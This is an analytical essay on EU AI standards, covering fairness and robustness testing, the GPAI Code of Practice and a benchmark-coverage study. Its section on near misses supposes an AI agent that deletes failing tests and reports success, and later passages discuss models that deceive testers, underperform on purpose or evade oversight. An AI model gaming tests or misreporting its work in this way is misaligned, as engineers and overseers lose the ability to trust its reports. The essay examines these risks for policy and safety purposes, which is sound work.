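The European Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. It argued that the judgments therefore do not cover drafts and minutes, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which hold the rights to the texts. The Commission also said that it had no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

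This is a defensible reading of the two judgments. In European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho agreed that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. But the committee has made its choices by the time the Commission cites a standard, and a reader of the final text cannot see which alternatives the committee rejected or who opposed them. On the Commission's own reasoning, EN 18286 has been part of EU law since October 2026, so the public interest in access now applies to its text, which standards bodies sell.

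Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, found no maladministration. The case page for the reply from the European Commission (2026) dates the decision to 25 November 2026. Anjinho accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. For example, the Commission had registered seven officials as observers in JTC 21 and kept the final review in-house instead of leaving it to outside consultants.

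Two days later, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Anjinho nevertheless called for more openness in how the standards are written. More openness would also make it easier to tell whether the language of trustworthiness shaped any clause.

Lawmakers may soon be able to change the rules under which JTC 21 works. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reported in October that the Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 law that sets those rules.

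## Fairness and robustness from guideline to test

Fairness is a moral idea that people debated long before AI, while robustness comes from engineering. The EU's expert group included both in its seven requirements for trustworthy AI in 2019, and standards committees have worked on both since. Comparing the two should show whether moral words and engineering words lead to different kinds of requirement.

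### From "unfair" to "unwanted" bias

The expert group's fairness requirement had three parts. For a vendor of recruitment software, avoiding unfair bias means not marking applicants down for their sex or origin. Accessibility means a blind applicant can use the application form. Participation means consulting applicants, or a trade union, before the software goes on sale. Gornet found the same three parts in two other influential charters, the Montréal Declaration and UNESCO's recommendation.

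Of the fairness guideline's three parts, bias, accessibility and participation, only bias became a subject for AI Act standards, through the duty in Article 10 to use representative data and examine them for bias. The Act mentions accessibility and participation elsewhere, but Gornet points out that the Commission requested no standards on them. Bias is also the part that anti-discrimination law would most easily have supplied without the word "trustworthy".

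Committees have since produced three documents on bias. ISO and IEC published the technical report TR 24027 in 2021, and CEN-CENELEC published the European edition, *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023*, in 2023. Its stated scope covers methods for measuring and assessing bias at every phase of a system's life. According to Gornet, it distinguishes between people's cognitive biases, bias in data and bias from engineering decisions, then gives formulas for measuring fairness, along with a few remedies. It does not recommend one formula over another, and as a technical report it contains no requirements.

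ISO/IEC TS 12791, published in 2024, covers how to treat bias in models that sort cases into categories or predict a number. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the limits of Europe's standards bodies, notes that TS 12791 is a technical specification, not a standard. Following it therefore gives a provider no presumption of conformity.

The draft European standard prEN 18283 is supposed to fill that gap. In February, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the drafters had held a three-day workshop in Delft and hoped to send the text to the Commission by 15 June. Trade unions used a five-week consultation on the March draft to propose more guidance on reducing bias. In mid-2026, CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* still described the standard as under development.

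The expert group wanted developers to avoid *unfair* bias, whereas ISO and IEC write about *unwanted* bias. According to ETUC's summary, prEN 18283 covers bias that the provider or deployer did not intend, with intent judged by what they specified for the system.

The drafters had a reason to avoid "unfair". A hiring model has to favour some applicants over others, so they needed a term for favouring that counts as a defect, and engineers can check a product against a specification more easily than against a theory of justice. But whether a bias is unfair does not depend on what the vendor wanted. Suppose the specification tells the software to prefer applicants with no career gaps. More women than men take long parental leave, so the software ranks women lower. The vendor intended the preference, though perhaps not its effect on women. European law can treat such a rule as indirect discrimination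 regardless of intent. The draft's scope also refers to the AI Act's framework, which may be enough to cover this case, but the final text would be safer if it addressed effects as well as intentions.

### Gornet's study of 42 standards

Gornet examined how far standards on fairness had moved beyond ethics charters. Gornet started with the AI Standards Hub, a British database of more than 400 AI standards. A search by its label for bias and discrimination returned 23 documents, of which 21 qualified. Gornet added 4 more from the database, 13 from ISO's website, 8 from CEN-CENELEC's and 6 from personal knowledge. Removing duplicates left 42 published or planned standards.

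Gornet graded each of the 42 standards from 1, for a general ethics document in which fairness is only implicit, to 3, for a standard mainly about fairness. Almost half came from ISO. Apart from a few on biometrics and health care, the 42 standards applied to AI in general. Bias was by far the most common subject. Of the standards devoted to fairness, only one, from BSI, dealt mainly with accessibility.

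Gornet was surprised that almost half of the 42 standards prescribed conduct, but their instructions were broad, such as to check data for bias or carry out a risk assessment. The standards devoted to fairness mostly gave information. Gornet found none that set a limit for any fairness measure, and concluded that fairness standards are hardly more precise than the ethics charters they were meant to put into practice, and that they reduce fairness to data quality and bias mitigation.

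The conclusion about narrowing is the better supported of the two. Gornet counted a document if it covered any aspect of fairness, even in passing, and included NIST's framework and an internal Microsoft standard, so the collection was bound to contain many general texts. Gornet also had to classify some standards from a description or preview, and had no access to TS 12791, which may contain some of the missing technical detail. The data stop in March 2025, before most of the work on prEN 18283.

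One standard in the collection, IEEE 7003, goes well beyond a charter. The standard, which an engineers' association published in December 2024, requires providers to keep a "bias profile", a record of how they considered bias throughout the system's life, and to document how well their data represent the people affected. An auditor can check both records, but a provider can keep them properly even if its system discriminates.

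### One hiring model, two verdicts

TR 24027 includes four common measures of fairness:

- *Demographic parity*: the software selects the same share of each group.
- *Equal opportunity*: it selects the same share of the qualified people in each group. This share is the true-positive rate.
- *Equalised odds*: it meets equal opportunity and also selects the same share of the unqualified people in each group.
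- *Predictive parity*: among the people it selects, the same share are qualified in each group.

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two ethnic groups apply for jobs through the same software, and 400 are qualified in Group A and 200 in Group B. The vendor first uses one cut-off score for everybody, then tries a separate cut-off for each group. This example leaves aside whether the law would allow separate cut-offs.

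| | Group A, single cut-off | Group B, single cut-off | Group A, separate cut-offs | Group B, separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people invited | 320 of 400 | 160 of 200 | 280 of 400 | 180 of 200 |
| Unqualified people invited | 60 of 600 | 80 of 800 | 30 of 600 | 130 of 800 |
| Selection rate | 38% | 24% | 31% | 31% |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% | 70% | 90% |

With a single cut-off, the software meets equal opportunity and equalised odds exactly but misses demographic parity by 14 percentage points. With separate cut-offs, it meets demographic parity exactly and misses equal opportunity by 20 points. It fails predictive parity either way. With the single cut-off, for example, 84% of the people invited from Group A are qualified, but only 67% of those from Group B.

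A group's selection rate is its true-positive rate times the share of its members who are qualified, plus its false-positive rate times the share who are not. With the single cut-off, that gives 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.38 for Group A and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.24 for Group B. If two groups have the same error rates but different shares of qualified people, their selection rates can match only when the software invites qualified and unqualified people equally often, which would make it useless for telling them apart.

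Gornet describes a real dispute of this kind over COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict whether offenders will commit another crime. Critics found that it penalised African Americans by one measure of fairness, while its maker showed that it was fair by another.

A standard could say that the provider "shall select a fairness measure suited to the intended use, document the reasons and report the result". The wording is invented, but Gornet warns that a requirement can amount to no more than this. A vendor with a single cut-off could then report on equal opportunity, where its gap is zero, while a vendor with separate cut-offs reports on demographic parity, where its gap is also zero. Both conform, and either could have calculated all four measures before choosing the one that made its system look fairest.

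Even a vendor acting in good faith would find it hard to choose a fairness measure. Equal opportunity depends on who counts as qualified, and a vendor that bases this on a firm's past hiring will carry over the firm's prejudices. Demographic parity, which is closer to what New York's bias audits of hiring tools examine, avoids that problem but ignores real differences in qualifications. Gornet also cites research finding that most bias tests were designed around US law and fall short of European non-discrimination law.

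After choosing which error to measure, testers still have to decide how to combine the results for several groups. Gornet discusses this in connection with NIST's tests of facial recognition. One system might wrongly reject 2% of people in each of five groups, while another wrongly rejects 1% in four groups and 6% in the fifth. Both average 2% across the groups, so the average hides the badly served group. The ratio between the worst and best groups' rates, six to one, reveals the disparity but is unstable. If the best group's rate falls to 0.5%, the ratio doubles to twelve to one, although the worst group's rate hasn't changed.

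A standard could stop vendors from publishing only the fairness figure that suits them, without settling which measure is morally right. It could require every provider of recruitment software to report each group's size, selection rate and both error rates. Gornet favours this general kind of disclosure, which would let regulators and judges decide what is acceptable.

### Noise, shifted data and attack

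Robustness looks easier to measure than fairness, because a tester can change the input and see whether performance drops. But Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that the term means little until somebody specifies which aspect of performance should stay stable and which changes the system should withstand.

They divide the changes into natural and adversarial ones. Natural changes are unintended and include *noise*, such as a blurred image, and *shifted data*, or cases that differ systematically from the training data. In an adversarial change, or *attack*, someone deliberately alters the input to make the model fail. The table applies this distinction to the hiring software with the single cut-off, using invented results.

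| Change | Example | Qualified people invited | Unqualified people invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary CVs | 80% | 10% |
| Noise | Scanned CVs with misread letters | 78% | 10% |
| Shifted data | CVs from a country that the training data barely cover | 65% | 9% |
| Attack | Unqualified people hide keywords in white text | 80% | 45% |

A system is robust if a chosen measure drops by no more than a chosen tolerance under a chosen change. Suppose the vendor measures the share of qualified people invited and tolerates a drop of five points. The software then passes the test for noise and fails the test for shifted data. It also passes the test for attack, with no drop at all, because the hidden text affects only unqualified people, who are not counted in this measure. An employer who has to interview those people would not consider the software robust to attack.

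Tamponi and colleagues give examples of how the right measure depends on the use. A filter that picks videos for children should let almost nothing harmful through, even if it blocks many harmless videos. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may accept many false alarms.

Robustness requires much the same choices as fairness, where somebody has to pick a measure, the groups to compare and how large a gap between them to tolerate. Robustness, an engineering term, seems more objective mainly because people argue less about who should make these choices.

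### From Article 15 to a separate draft

EU lawmakers turned the guidelines' "technical robustness and safety" into a legal duty in Article 15 of the AI Act. The article requires as much resilience as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, but gives no measures or limits. It treats attacks as a matter of cybersecurity, which has its own draft standard, CEN's *prEN 18282*. That draft has been in public enquiry since May 2026. A vendor may therefore have to consult one standard about misread letters and another about hidden keywords.

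The main international texts on robustness are the ISO/IEC 24029 series, which covers only neural networks. A vendor whose software uses decision trees gets little help from them. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023) describes the first part as background on existing methods. Tamponi and colleagues call it a harmonised standard, but it is a technical report and requires nothing. It covers three families of methods:

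- *Statistical* methods compare performance on ordinary and altered test data.
- *Formal* methods prove mathematically that no change within stated limits can alter the output, but they depend on restrictive assumptions.
- *Empirical* methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement.

The second part covers formal methods in more detail. A third part, on statistical methods, was in a final ballot until April 2026, according to ETUC.

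In Europe, JTC 21's draft standard prEN 18229-2 covers both accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 planned to include a method for adapting the requirements to particular uses, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. ETUC's summary from February 2026 doesn't mention such a method. It may still be in the draft, but if JTC 21 dropped it, a recruitment vendor could not use it to work out which changes to test.

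The committee then split the framework further. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists logging, transparency and human oversight as parts 1 to 3. Accuracy became part 4, whose scope CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes as not specific to any sector. Robustness became part 5, a project that DIN dates to 4 August 2026. That leaves 16 months before the duties for recruitment software begin, although JTC 21 can reuse its earlier text.

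The split may make each document easier to finish, but the accuracy and robustness standards have to use compatible measures, because robustness is defined by a drop from the normal performance that the accuracy standard will cover. The renumbering has already caused a small problem. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, published a voluntary robustness guide for use until the standards are ready, and it refers readers to prEN 18229-2, which is now the number of the transparency standard.

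### Tests for each use

Tamponi and colleagues think one general standard cannot tell providers enough. To support this, they compare two studies of similar image-recognition models. One model detects kidney cancer in tissue samples, and researchers tested it against six kinds of attack at three strengths. The other detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Researchers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American images as well. Both teams used the same measure of how well a model separates sick from healthy cases, and compared scores before and after the attacks or the switch to American images.

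The comparison shows that researchers chose different tests for the two products, but not that the products need different tests. A kidney-cancer model will also be used in unfamiliar hospitals and with unfamiliar scanners, and somebody could tamper with an X-ray. A hospital would want both kinds of test for both products. A product's use is a more convincing reason to vary the tolerable drop in performance, which should be smaller for a clinical decision than for a video recommendation.

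Tamponi and colleagues propose a layered system. General standards would set shared terms and principles, and standards for each field would list the changes that matter there, their causes and ways to reduce the harm. The European standards bodies would also run a repository of current tests and benchmarks, where providers could add new methods and experiences. The repository would help because committees revise standards slowly, while a benchmark may be out of date within months.

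The Commission's original request gives the proposal some support. Tamponi and colleagues read it to mean that standards should at least offer providers a range of technical options, with guidance on applying them, and may include specifications for particular uses. But a list of options still lets the provider choose, as the fairness clause did. The repository would also carry no presumption of conformity, unlike a cited standard. If companies can suggest tests, they will tend to suggest ones their products pass, so someone independent would have to edit the repository.

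### Who should set the limit?

Bisconti and Galisai would have each sector's standards set error rates, because no single figure suits every use. Where nobody yet knows the right figure, they suggest standards could require a staged release, in which the provider starts with few users and watches for early signs of harm. CEN-CENELEC lists Bisconti among the experts involved in the trustworthiness framework, so Bisconti has a stake, but the argument does not depend on it.

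Gornet goes further on fairness and opposes thresholds even in standards for a single use. Gornet argues that setting a threshold would mean deciding how much discrimination to accept, which is a job for lawmakers and judges, and that companies would stop improving once their products were "fair enough".

The kind of word matters here, because people object in principle to thresholds for fairness but not to a limit on how far a model's accuracy may drop when letters are misread. The objection to fairness thresholds is less decisive than it looks, though. Gornet concedes that safety standards routinely contain thresholds, although they also protect a fundamental right, the right to life. Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that harmonised standards should take fundamental rights into account because the risks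 they are meant to reduce include risks to those rights. The presumption of conformity also covers only the AI Act, so a rejected applicant could still sue under anti-discrimination law. A threshold could also serve as a warning. If the gap between groups exceeded five points, for example, the provider would have to explain or reduce it before release, but a smaller gap would not count as proof of fairness.

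Without a threshold, providers judge their own systems by a measure and limit they choose. The Act lets providers of recruitment software carry out their own conformity assessment, so no outsider has to see those choices before the product goes on sale. An authority may object later, but by then employers will have used the software on real applicants.

Published grades are another possibility. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, describes a German specification, VDE SPEC 90012, that rates how far a product fulfils values such as privacy and transparency but sets no minimum. Buyers can compare products and set their own requirements. This works better for employers than for job applicants, because employers choose the software.

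In the hiring example, the gap between the groups under the single cut-off ranges from zero to more than 17 points depending on the measure, so a five-point limit would mean nothing until somebody specified the measure. Committees could specify one for recruitment without agreeing on a limit. But the new standards that EU lawmakers called for in 2026 are for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, not recruitment software. Unless prEN 18283 specifies a measure, vendors will go on choosing their own until a regulator or a court objects.

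## Safety properties that the trustworthiness lists left out

Committees have at least tried to make fairness and robustness testable. Other safety properties barely appear in the main texts on trustworthy AI. A company can follow those texts without finding out whether its model could help somebody make a nerve agent, or whether the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

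### Eleven properties in five texts

In the table, "required" means that a company must deal with the property to comply with the law or to claim conformity with the standard. The EU guidelines, the OECD principles and NIST's framework are voluntary, so they can only mention a property. Five of the rows need a definition:

- *Dangerous capabilities* are abilities that could help somebody cause mass harm, such as writing code that shuts down a power grid.
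- *Deceptive behaviour* means that a system misleads the people who test or oversee it.
- *Unintended goals* are results that a system works towards although its developer wanted something else.
- *Loss of human control* means that people can no longer reliably correct or stop a system.
- *Model weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them has the model.

| Property | EU guidelines (2019) | OECD (2024 text) | NIST 1.0 (2023) | ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | AI Act, Articles 9 to 15 |
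|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned | Required |
| Fairness | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Required |
| Transparency | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Required, unless the company justifies an exclusion | Required |
| Human oversight | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Required |
| Security against attack | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Required |
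| Safe shutdown | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent | Required |
| Dangerous capabilities | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Deceptive behaviour | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Unintended goals | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Loss of human control | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Protection of model weights | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |

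Shutdown and the protection of model weights get more coverage than one might expect. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* recommends being able to shut down or modify systems that depart from their expected behaviour, and it lists the "exfiltration of models" among common security concerns. The EU's expert group mentioned "model leakage". ISO/IEC 42001, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2024) reproduces without changes, mentions model stealing in its guidance. Article 15 of the AI Act covers "confidentiality attacks", which probably include copying a model by querying it many times, but may not include stealing the file that contains its weights.

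These passages treat theft mainly as a loss to the company. NIST puts models in the same phrase as "other intellectual property". But if a stolen model can help design a pathogen, most of the danger falls on people outside the company, so a company that protects the weights only as far as its own losses justify will protect them too little.

The empty rows are also not fully independent. NIST borrowed definitions from ISO and IEC, and it published a table that matches its subcategories to clauses in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The four gaps shared by all five texts are therefore not evidence of five separate decisions to leave something out.

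### Near misses

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to make a program pass its tests. The agent deletes the failing tests and reports success. It has pursued a clean test result instead of a working program, and its report has misled the engineer in charge.

Several of the texts come close to covering this case. The OECD's 2024 clause on overriding and decommissioning systems covers "undesired behaviour", and NIST wants organisations to be able to deactivate systems whose outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use". A fallback plan under the EU guidelines might make the agent stop and ask a human before continuing. TS 8200, the ISO/IEC document on controllability, comes closest, because it covers how a person takes over from a system and how to test the handover.

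All of these measures depend on somebody noticing a problem. The engineer who reads "all tests passed" has no reason to press a stop button, start the fallback plan or take over. To catch the problem, the company would have to check the agent's reports against what it did, and none of the five texts specifically calls for that.

The EU guidelines warn against AI that deceives people, but the warning is about chatbots that pass as human or manipulate their users. A company could address this warning by labelling the chatbot, which would not help the engineer.

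The existing concept closest to dangerous capabilities is misuse. The OECD calls for safeguards against "intentional misuse", and Article 9 of the AI Act covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. Both texts start from the ways people are likely to use a product, though a conscientious chatbot provider might still conclude that it should test whether its chatbot helps with weapons. Starting from likely uses works for recruitment software, which has only a handful. The provider of a general-purpose model cannot list every use in advance, so it also has to find out what the model is able to do.

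*AI Agents Under EU Law* supports a more generous reading of the Act. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that a standard for human oversight has to deal with agents that take many steps without approval, and they name evasion of oversight as a risk when developers train agents by rewarding results. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. If they are right, Articles 9 and 14 already cover some of the empty rows.

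However, a provider would have to work this out for itself, and an auditor needs a clause to check against. Because the texts of the draft standards are confidential, Nannini and colleagues describe most of them only by their scope. They also quote a report by the Future Society, a policy organisation, which expected the standards to "likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

In a footnote, Nannini and colleagues assign systems that change their own goals to "the domain of science fiction". The phrase they reject comes from the SC 42 vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, which describes a system able to modify its goals without outside control. The committee defined such a system but attached no requirement to it. The footnote also does not cover the much more ordinary failure of the agent in the example, which had learned the wrong goal and never changed it.

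### Why the gaps arose

The word "trustworthiness" may be partly responsible for these omissions. ISO and IEC define it in terms of stakeholders' expectations, and people's expectations are mostly about what a product is for. An employer who buys recruitment software expects it to rank applicants accurately and has probably never considered whether the underlying model can explain how to culture anthrax.

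But members of the public are stakeholders too, and they would expect a chatbot not to help with anthrax. The US committee that defined trustworthy networks in 1999 said they should do only what people require, which would rule out the agent that deletes tests. The technical requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act don't use the word "trustworthy", yet they have the same four gaps. Product-safety law explains the gaps better than the word does, because that law assesses a product against its intended purpose, and a general-purpose model doesn't have one.

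The documents' age better explains some of the rows. The EU guidelines and the original OECD principles date from 2019, when language models struggled to write a coherent page and had no dangerous capabilities worth testing, so leaving those capabilities out didn't require a decision. NIST released its framework in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. In an appendix, it conceded that existing frameworks could not "confront the challenging risks related to generative AI" and noted that failures in large pre-trained models are hard to predict.

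The age of the lists explains much less about why they left out unintended goals and loss of control, since the expert group had already discussed misaligned AI in its draft of December 2018. The OECD revised its principles in May 2024, over a year after the release of GPT-4. Its report to ministers mentioned the danger of losing control over AI, but on this subject the revised principles cover only ways to override or retire a system, which depend on people still having control.

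Committees may also have avoided properties that nobody could test. Deception is especially hard to test for, since a model that detects the test can behave well until it is over.

Yet all five texts include fairness, even though people still disagree about how to measure it. NIST also asks organisations to document the risks that they "will not – or cannot" measure (Measure 1.1) and to consider how to track risks for which no metrics exist yet (Measure 3.2). It could have named deception in either place.

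The word "trustworthy" explains these omissions less than other causes do. Dangerous capabilities are probably missing because the texts are old, and the gaps in the Act's high-risk rules probably come from its product-safety model. Deception is hard to test for, which helps explain why revisions have not added it. Leaving out loss of control looks more like a choice, at least in the EU guidelines, because some members of the expert group raised the subject and others had it reduced to a footnote.

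### A second vocabulary

Some of the missing properties did get into policy documents after 2022, at first under the old name.

In January 2023 Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, published a taxonomy of 150 properties of trustworthiness, organised by NIST's characteristics and the stages of a system's life. That November Anthony Barrett, Newman and others at Berkeley published a profile that applied NIST's risk management framework to general-purpose models. NIST lets organisations set their own risk tolerance, but the Berkeley group asked developers to set thresholds that would rule out unacceptable risks. It also asked them to have people attack the model to find weaknesses, and to consider catastrophic harm before deciding whether to go ahead. Every recommendation fitted into one of NIST's existing subcategories.

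NIST published its own profile for generative AI in July 2024, in a series called "Trustworthy and Responsible AI". The profile covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. One is easier access to information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Others include confabulation (confident false statements), harmful bias, loss of privacy, weaker information security and environmental damage. NIST suggests more than 200 actions and links each to a subcategory of the main framework. Like the main framework, the profile sets no thresholds.

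NIST's final list of 12 risks does not include loss of control. The April 2024 draft listed two related problems, mis-specified goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems, under a risk called "human-AI configuration". The final definition of that risk omits both and covers people who rely too much on a system or become emotionally attached to it.

The Berkeley and NIST profiles are good evidence that the vocabulary of trustworthiness can cover dangerous capabilities, but governments began to prefer other words. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office. It kept testing models under the new name,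 as the US centre did after it was renamed that June.

The EU adopted similar wording in July 2025. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose models has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and "safety and security". The last applies only to models with *systemic risk*, meaning risk large enough to affect the whole EU market. The AI Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others.

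### What the Code of Practice requires

A provider that signs the safety and security chapter accepts ten commitments. The table shows the parts that go furthest beyond the trustworthiness texts.

| Subject | What the provider must do under the Code | Closest duty or advice in the five texts |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | Always assess CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control; look for others | Article 9: known and foreseeable risks, with no such list |
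| Testing | Evaluate what the model can do and tends to do; guard against a model that underperforms on purpose; in most cases, bring in independent evaluators | NIST: involve assessors from outside the development team |
| Acceptance | Define levels of risk in advance; go ahead only if the risks are acceptable | Article 9: acceptable residual risk and thresholds set in advance |
| Model weights | Protect them against outsiders, insiders and the model itself | NIST: a mention of model theft |
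| Incidents | Report a serious security breach, including theft of the weights, within five days | NIST: communicate incidents to those affected |

The Code covers all four of the empty rows. It describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals among the possible causes.

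Under the trustworthiness texts, a developer about to release a new model would ask whether it suits its intended use and treats people fairly. Under the Code, the developer must also try to get dangerous help out of the model, using methods at least as good as those a determined attacker might use. It must consider whether a poor score means that the model lacks the ability or is holding back. It must then compare the results with the levels it set earlier, add safeguards if necessary, and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

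The developer still chooses the levels. One developer might stop when its model gives an untrained person some help with a known pathogen, while another might stop only when its model can guide that person through every step. Both would have defined a level and kept to it, much as the two triage vendors could both get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The Code improves on the certificate by naming the four risks, so a developer cannot leave one out of scope, and by requiring reasons that the AI Office can question.

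Much of the Code is about organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains Commitment 8, under which a provider must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who own it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The provider must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A safety team needs time on the company's chips, for example, to run the tests the Code requires. The Commission notes that these measures reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries. They would fit just as well in a code on "trustworthy" models, so they did not come from the new vocabulary either.

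Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act requires providers of these models to evaluate and secure them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The Commission had still not requested harmonised standards for these models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament briefing, so the Code has to stand in for them for now.

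As Nannini and colleagues explain, the Act thus gives separate duties to the provider of a model and to a vendor that builds a product on it, such as a recruitment agent. The provider has to test the model for deception if it is large enough to count as a systemic risk. The vendor has to make human oversight of the agent effective, which would be easier if it knew how often the model misreports its own work. But the provider's full report goes to the AI Office, and the vendor may see only a summary. If the vendor uses a smaller model, perhaps nobody will have tested it for deception.

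### How far do common benchmarks cover the Code?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined whether popular benchmarks measure the 13 capabilities the Code lists, such as autonomy and tool use, and the nine *propensities*, or tendencies, such as bias and lawlessness.

The researchers reviewed the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and chose five widely used benchmarks, then added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. Together these contain 194,955 questions, too many to classify by hand, so human experts and three AI models labelled the same sample of 597. The labels from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the experts' most closely, so the researchers used it to label the rest. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.75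 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. A question could have several labels. No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research, and none tested collusion or conflict between AI systems.

Prandi and colleagues then grouped the labels under the Code's four main risks. The last column of the table covers only the questions about the most relevant capabilities.

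| Risk | Questions counted | Largest group among them | Questions on the central capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 (88.2%) | Hallucination: 104,640 | Manipulating, persuading or deceiving: 642 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 (0.8%) | Lawlessness: 1,353 | Offensive cyber: 31 |
| CBRN weapons | 3,396 (1.7%) | Tendency to use abilities harmfully: 1,857 | CBRN: 17 |
| Loss of control | 844 (0.4%) | Misalignment: 813 | Evading oversight, self-replication or AI research: 0 |

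Prandi and colleagues take the first row to mean that industry is well equipped to measure misinformation and stereotyping. The row provides little information about manipulation. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, where a wrong answer about chemistry counts as a hallucination. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, are about manipulating people. The bottom row's 0.4% overstates coverage, since most of the questions on misalignment test what a model knows about ethical theories, and only 31 questions remain without those.

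The totals require some caution because Prandi and colleagues count 115,700 questions in MMLU, while the test that developers report on has about 14,000. Their figure matches the full dataset, which includes almost 100,000 practice questions for training, so about half of the questions in their collection are not used to measure models in practice. The labels for Humanity's Last Exam also look doubtful. Gemini labeled 1,852 of its 2,500 questions as testing a tendency to use abilities harmfully, although the exam consists mostly of difficult academic problems. The experts' sample included only 30 questions from this exam, too few to reveal such an error reliably.

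Prandi and colleagues left tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, out of their collection of benchmarks, although they found that OpenAI and Anthropic both used them. They also left out coding benchmarks, although coding is a large part of AI research. The 17 questions on CBRN weapons therefore show that general knowledge tests are a poor way to look for this risk, but they don't show that developers fail to look for it. To find out whether its model can evade oversight, a developer would have to build a realistic task and watch what the model does, rather than rely on multiple-choice questions.

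Even with these corrections, the zeros suggest that a provider can prove little about these risks with standard tests. A company that answered the AI Office with its scores on these six benchmarks would have told it almost nothing about three of the four risks and not much about manipulation. The zeros also partly support the view that committees left out what they could not test, because a drafter in 2025 who wanted to cite an established public benchmark for evading oversight would not have found one in this collection.

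### What the safety texts neglect

People who work on discrimination and privacy can likewise complain that AI safety work leaves out their concerns. The British institute dropped bias from its focus when it announced its new name. The first draft of the EU Code, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among its six main risks. The final version lists four and omits discrimination.

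The Code does list discriminatory bias among its nine propensities, and providers must consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks. But a provider must then judge whether the harm is systemic. Suppose thousands of employers use the same model to screen applications, and it slightly undervalues those from women. Each employer might lose a few good applicants a year and never notice, while across the EU the model would harm many women. A provider could reasonably treat this as systemic, but the Code does not require it to start by considering this kind of harm, as it does for weapons.

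Redress is a clearer omission. The Code does not require the provider to give an explanation to a woman whom the software rejects, and it gives her no way to complain. She would have to rely on the employer's duties under the AI Act, on data protection law or on anti-discrimination law.

Because of those other laws, this gap is less serious in the EU than the gap in the trustworthiness texts. European courts were hearing discrimination cases long before the Code existed, but no earlier EU law required developers to check whether their models mislead the people testing them. The omission may be more serious in Britain. Its institute can examine some advanced models before release, while an equality regulator that received a complaint years later would probably not have the same access or expertise.

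Covering weapons did not require dropping bias. The methods overlap, since a team that can test whether a model helps with pathogens can also test whether it treats matching job applications from men and women differently. NIST put chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, privacy and harmful bias in the same list of 12 risks.

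## Whether audits and compliance changed

Guidelines, laws and standards show what their drafters wanted from companies, but not what happened next. Auditors may have started using the vocabulary of trustworthiness. Companies may have changed their practices, for example by testing for bias before each release. AI systems may have started behaving differently, for example by making fewer mistakes about older people.

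Evidence for one of these changes is not evidence for the others. A recruitment vendor can rename its quality checklist a "trustworthiness assessment" without changing any of the questions. It can also run a new bias test each month and ignore the results, in which case applicants get the same treatment as before.

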